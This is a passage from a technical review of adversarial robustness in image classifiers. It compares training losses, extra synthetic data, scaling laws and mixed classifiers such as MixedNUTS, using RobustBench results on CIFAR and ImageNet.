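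The ImageNet result is harder to interpret. MixedNUTS is one point more robust than its robust component here but one point less robust in the designers' test. A mixture can beat its robust component because a single perturbation has to deal with both classifiers. But the component's accuracy also differs between the two evaluations, by 0.7 points on clean images and 2.3 points under AutoAttack, so the groups probably used different images or prepared them differently. Xie and colleagues did not run their 17-attack ensemble on ImageNet.

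None of these attacks specifically targets the mixing network or the logit transformation. The MixedNUTS model on RobustBench has the designers' substitute gradient built in, so anyone who attacks that copy with a standard program is partly relying on the designers' own attack. Xie and colleagues' test is independent and broad, but it is no more closely tailored to the defence than the designers' attacks. In April 2026, RobustBench still credited its lowest CIFAR-100 result for MixedNUTS to the original evaluation, and for adaptive smoothing on the same dataset it listed no result lower than plain AutoAttack's.

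Unfamiliar types of attack are a different test, because the robust component has not trained against them either. According to Bai and colleagues, *OODRobustBench*, a 2023 benchmark for such cases, found adaptive smoothing more robust than its robust component and better than the other models it compared. This is encouraging because the method might have overfitted to APGD, but an unfamiliar perturbation is not necessarily designed to fool the mixing network.

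Other recent defences raise the same difficulty. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) combines a network's usual final layer with one that classifies by distance, and finds that the distance-based layer is less sensitive to perturbations. The combination obstructs gradients and makes the output jump between values, so an ordinary attack would overstate its robustness. Testing it therefore required building a surrogate attack, as it did for MixedNUTS.

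## Comparing the methods with data, architecture and attack held equal

RobustBench runs the same AutoAttack on every entry, and some entries also share an architecture and the number of images added to the training set. Comparing those entries is a fairer test of the losses, though their training runs still differ in other ways.

The table pairs entries from April 2026. The baselines that use one million synthetic images come from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). These images were produced by a generative model trained only on the original training set. The baselines with more images come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). All the baselines use the TRADES loss, which HAT, SCORE and the improved KL loss modify. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack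 at 8/255, both in percent.

| Data set and network | Synthetic images | TRADES baseline | Modified loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 87.33 / 60.75 | HAT: 88.16 / 60.97 | +0.83 / +0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 87.33 / 60.75 | SCORE: 88.61 / 61.04 | +1.28 / +0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54 / 64.25 | SCORE: 89.01 / 63.35 | +0.47 / −0.90 |
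| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 1 million | 83.53 / 56.66 | HAT: 86.86 / 57.09 | +3.33 / +0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 / 67.31 | Improved KL: 92.16 / 67.73 | −0.28 / +0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 62.41 / 32.06 | SCORE: 63.66 / 31.08 | +1.25 / −0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 63.56 / 34.64 | SCORE: 65.56 / 33.05 | +2.00 / −1.59 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 1 million | 56.87 / 28.50 | HAT: 61.50 / 28.88 | +4.63 / +0.38 |
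| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 72.58 / 38.83 | Improved KL: 73.85 / 39.18 | +1.27 / +0.35 |

An additional attack lowered the first baseline slightly further, to 60.73%.

Every gain in robust accuracy is under half a point. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten copies of a WideResNet-28-10 without added images, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. The gains in clean accuracy are larger, and HAT's are largest on the small PreActResNet-18. SCORE loses robust accuracy in three of its four pairs.

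SCORE falls behind the WideResNet baselines partly because they were trained with CutMix, a data augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another. Pang and colleagues left it out, as Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli had done for HAT, because they found that its benefit might depend on how the training program splits work between processors. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, the WideResNet-28-10 baseline leads SCORE by a point under attack, but the same baseline trained without CutMix trails SCORE by 4.5 points on clean images and 0.3 under attack. A fair comparison with the leaderboard's baseline would need a SCORE network trained with CutMix.

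HAT and SCORE also reach almost the same trade-off. With a WideResNet-28-10 and a million synthetic images, SCORE averages 87.89% clean and 61.11% robust accuracy at $\beta = 4$, and 88.60% and 60.89% at $\beta = 3$. HAT's result is less than 0.1 points below the straight line between SCORE's two results. HAT adds deliberately mislabelled images and SCORE replaces a divergence with squared error, so a setting they share may explain their gains better than either idea does. That setting could be a low $\beta$, which probably accounts for much of SCORE's gain in clean accuracy.

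### Extra photographs and training details

MART does badly among the entries trained with half a million extra images. On a WideResNet-28-10, it has 87.50% clean and 56.29% robust accuracy, while the TRADES-based model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has 89.69% and 59.53%.

Gowal and colleagues retrained models with the TRADES and MART losses in one pipeline, using the same architecture and the photographs from the 2019 entry. MART reached 90.45% clean and 58.25% robust accuracy, 2.1 points higher than TRADES on clean images and 1.2 points lower under attack. Most of the gap between them on the leaderboard therefore seems to come from training settings other than the loss. Plain adversarial training scores slightly higher than MART on both measures.

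The same experiments confirmed that PGD can overstate the robustness of models trained with MART. One WideResNet-70-16 trained with MART had 71.08% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger combination of attacks.

Gowal and colleagues also measured how much some of the other settings matter:

- Selecting the half million photographs again, with a different classifier, raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points.
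- Showing the network seven added images for every three originals, instead of equal numbers, raised it by 0.95 points.
- Averaging the network's weights over training added 0.7 points.
- Replacing the activation function with a smoother one added 1.1 points.

Each of these exceeds every robust gain in the table of pairs. Their WideResNet-28-10 entry, which still uses TRADES, has 89.48% clean accuracy and 62.80% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is 3.3 points higher than the 2019 entry's, at almost the same clean accuracy. Matching the architecture and the number of images is therefore not enough to isolate the effect of a loss.

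### What added images and larger networks contribute

The next table shows results for one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, as the CIFAR-10 training set grows. The first five rows come from Rebuffi and colleagues, who used TRADES with weight averaging for all five. The last two are leaderboard entries from 2021 and 2023. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack or, where a result from one additional attack is available, the lower of the two.

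| Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| The original 50,000 | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| The original 50,000, with CutMix | 86.22% | 57.50% |
| 1 million synthetic images added | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| 1 million synthetic images added, with CutMix | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 500,000 real photographs added | 89.42% | 63.05% |
| 100 million synthetic images added | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 20 million images from newer generators added | 92.44% | 67.31% |

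Extra data raises both clean and robust accuracy, which no setting of $\beta$ can do. Between the fourth row and the last, clean accuracy rises by 5.1 points and robust accuracy by 6.6, while the best modified loss on this network gained 1.3 and 0.3 points. The quality of the extra images matters as well as their number, since the 20 million newer images gave better results than the 100 million older ones, although the two training runs may differ in other ways.

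Images from a generative model can help even when the model was trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. To find out why, Rebuffi and colleagues used a measure of perceptual similarity to find each new image's nearest neighbour among the training set, the test set and the other new images. Of the images made with mixup, 96% were closest to a training image and 0.3% to a test image, compared with 22% and 20% of the images from the diffusion model. The diffusion model thus fills in regions where test images also lie, while mixup mostly produces variations on training images.

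The diffusion images added 6.3 points of robust accuracy, while a million images from each of two older types of generative model added only 1.6 and 1.1 points. Only the diffusion images prevented robust overfitting. A network trained on the million diffusion images alone was more robust than one trained on the 50,000 originals alone.

Larger networks improve robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. With the million synthetic images and no CutMix, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 (36 million parameters) to a WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 2.9 points. Depth can also improve robustness. Gowal and colleagues found that a WideResNet-46-15 was 0.7 to 1.0 points more robust than a shallower, wider network that took about as long to train.

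### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far such gains could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. All the runs used TRADES with $\beta = 5$. They then fitted the test loss with a formula based on scaling laws for language models:

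$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the training images, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real images.

The cost of training grows in proportion to $ND$. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when

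$$\frac{aA}{N^a} = \frac{bB}{D^b},$$

because at that point a small percentage increase in either quantity lowers the loss equally. With good synthetic images, the best $N$ grows as the 0.48 power of the budget and the best $D$ as the 0.52 power. Ten times the computation should therefore go to a network about three times larger and about 3.3 times as many images.

By this rule, the previous best network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8 on more images. This network has 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the WideResNet-70-16, and reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. With a larger budget, they trained a WideResNet-94-16 that reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, the highest robust accuracy on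 the leaderboard. They used 300 million distinct synthetic images to train it and showed it 500 million images in total.

Such runs take a lot of compute because the training program has to attack every image. Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes and count an ordinary backward pass as two, so an ordinary update takes three. With TRADES and a ten-step attack, an update takes one pass for the clean prediction, 20 for the attack, two for the loss and four for the final gradient. The total is 27, or nine times as many as an ordinary update.

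The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. The largest run used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion.

The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a simple power law, with no constant $E$, to the lowest losses from one image generator. It predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, which is below the minimum possible loss of about 0.55 given by the two formulas that include such a constant for the same images. The curves alone are therefore weak evidence that a limit exists, though all three formulas show slow progress through scale.

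### Errors that people share

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested the predicted limit by having three members of the research team label the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The network misclassifies 632 of these even without an attack. The three labelled the attacked versions first and the clean ones later. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked images right, 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked images right.

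If people labeled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be about 90.5%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but the match may be partly a coincidence. The estimate relies on that assumption and on results from three people who knew the project, and the attack targeted the network rather than people.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for example when an image of a horse now looked like another animal. The others showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

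This challenges the usual assumption that a budget of 8/255 never changes an image's true label, and gives some support to SCORE's premise that the right prediction can change within the budget. But the 727 images can't just be deleted from the benchmark, because each perturbation was made for one network, and AutoAttack would perturb the same photographs differently for another. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on standard ones.

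### Mixtures and their costs

The table gives the costs that Bai and colleagues report for the mixed classifiers on CIFAR-10, with computation in billions of operations per image.

| Classifier | Parameters | Computation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust component of adaptive smoothing | 267 million | 77.6 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 567 million | 117.3 | 95.23% | 68.06% |
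| Robust component of MixedNUTS | 267 million | 121.0 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| MixedNUTS | 500 million | 151.0 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Standard component of both | 232 million | 30.0 | 98.50% | 0.00% |

MixedNUTS needs 25% more computation than its robust component, and adaptive smoothing needs 51% more. The leaderboard lists the robust component of MixedNUTS as a plain WideResNet-70-16, but Bai and colleagues used a modified version with better accuracy. MixedNUTS loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy relative to that version, but the loss would appear to be only 1.0 point if the plain network were used for comparison.

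On ImageNet, the two components of MixedNUTS are about the same size, so the mixture doubles the computation of its robust half.

A single network can also need less computation than a mixture. The WideResNet-82-8 of Bartoldson and colleagues needs less than a third of the computation of a plain WideResNet-70-16, and so about a sixth of what MixedNUTS needs. Its robust accuracy is 1.9 points higher than that of MixedNUTS, and its clean accuracy is 2.1 points lower.

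Both mixtures do much better than choosing at random between two networks, even when one of the two is the best single network. At the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS, choosing at random between the WideResNet-94-16 and the standard component would guarantee only about 51% robust accuracy, compared with 69.71% for MixedNUTS. No leaderboard entry uses the WideResNet-94-16 in a mixture like these two. If one did and kept 98% of the network's robust accuracy, as MixedNUTS does with its own robust component, it would reach about 72%.

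#### The standard component's training data

The standard component in both mixtures is a ResNet-152 from 2020, pre-trained on a large collection of photographs from outside CIFAR-10, which gives the mixtures information that the single networks lack. RobustBench therefore marks both mixtures as using extra data. The robust components were trained only on CIFAR-10 and synthetic images derived from it.

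This probably explains much of the clean gain on CIFAR-10. RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10, trained without extra data, is less accurate on clean images than either mixture. With that network as its standard component, a mixture would have far fewer errors to correct. The best single network on the leaderboard that used extra photographs has 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy, and both mixtures dominate it. But it was trained without synthetic images, while the mixtures' robust components used 50 million, so this comparison isn't fair either.

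Bai and colleagues compared mixtures with TRADES networks of the same architecture and training data. Both the plain mixture and MixedNUTS had a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than the TRADES networks, and MixedNUTS had the best. The advantage of mixing therefore does not depend entirely on pre-training, though the two extra points of clean accuracy at the top of the leaderboard may depend entirely on it.

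### Which classifiers remain undominated

The next table lists the entries that no other entry in the same group dominates. It leaves out standard models and uses the lowest known robust accuracy for each entry. The last two groups contain only WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without added real or synthetic images.

| Group | Undominated entries | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all entries | WideResNet-94-16, TRADES | 93.68% | 73.71% |
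| | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100, all entries | WideResNet-70-16, TRADES | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-10, no added images | *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| | *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) | 88.71% | 57.81% |
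| | *Sensible adversarial learning* (2019) | 91.51% | 34.22% |
| | Jacobian regularization (2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-100, no added images | Improved KL loss with learned augmentations | 65.93% | 32.52% |
| | *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) | 68.75% | 31.85% |
| | Guidance by a clean network, without the TRADES penalty | 70.25% | 27.16% |

In the two unrestricted groups, the only single networks left were trained with ordinary TRADES and a large amount of synthetic data. Adaptive smoothing is on the CIFAR-10 list only because its clean accuracy is 0.04 percentage points higher than that of MixedNUTS, a difference of four test images that means little.

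In the restricted CIFAR-10 group, the 2022 augmentation strategy dominates the original TRADES network, the improved KL loss and clean-network guidance. On CIFAR-100, the improved KL loss and clean-network guidance do better, each offering a trade-off that the augmentation strategy does not. The guided network's attack budget was 7.9/255, which gives it a slight advantage in these comparisons.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

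The newest CIFAR-10 entries in the April 2026 leaderboard date from 2024, so later methods have to be compared using the results in their own papers. Most of these papers use small networks without added images, which Wang and colleagues describe as the conventional rule for a fair test. None of the later methods covered here comes close to the top of the full leaderboard, but they can be compared with its restricted groups.

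On CIFAR-10, the 2022 augmentation strategy reaches 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18. Robust Alignment, which is four years newer, has 3.0 points less clean accuracy and 0.8 points less robust accuracy when combined with ReBAT on a PreActResNet-18, a network of similar size. On CIFAR-100, Robust Alignment has 0.4 points more robust accuracy than the augmentation strategy but 8.5 points less clean accuracy.

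Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with CutMix in 2021. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.3 points lower than that of Robust Alignment on the same architecture, but its robust accuracy is 5.7 points higher. They trained it for 400 epochs and used weight averaging, so the difference reflects the whole training recipe and not just the loss.

On a WideResNet-34-10, the same augmentation strategy also dominates both evidential training (2026) with basic augmentation and RPAT (2025) combined with ReBAT.

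The two-learner method from *Generalist++* (2025) is the exception. Its WideResNet-32-10 reaches 91.03% clean and 52.91% robust accuracy, and no other network in the restricted CIFAR-10 group dominates it. The network from *Sensible adversarial learning* has half a point more clean accuracy but almost 19 points less robust accuracy. The *Generalist++* result comes from the method's own paper. Training the same architecture with CutMix, weight averaging and a lower $\beta$ would show how much of the lead comes from the second learner.
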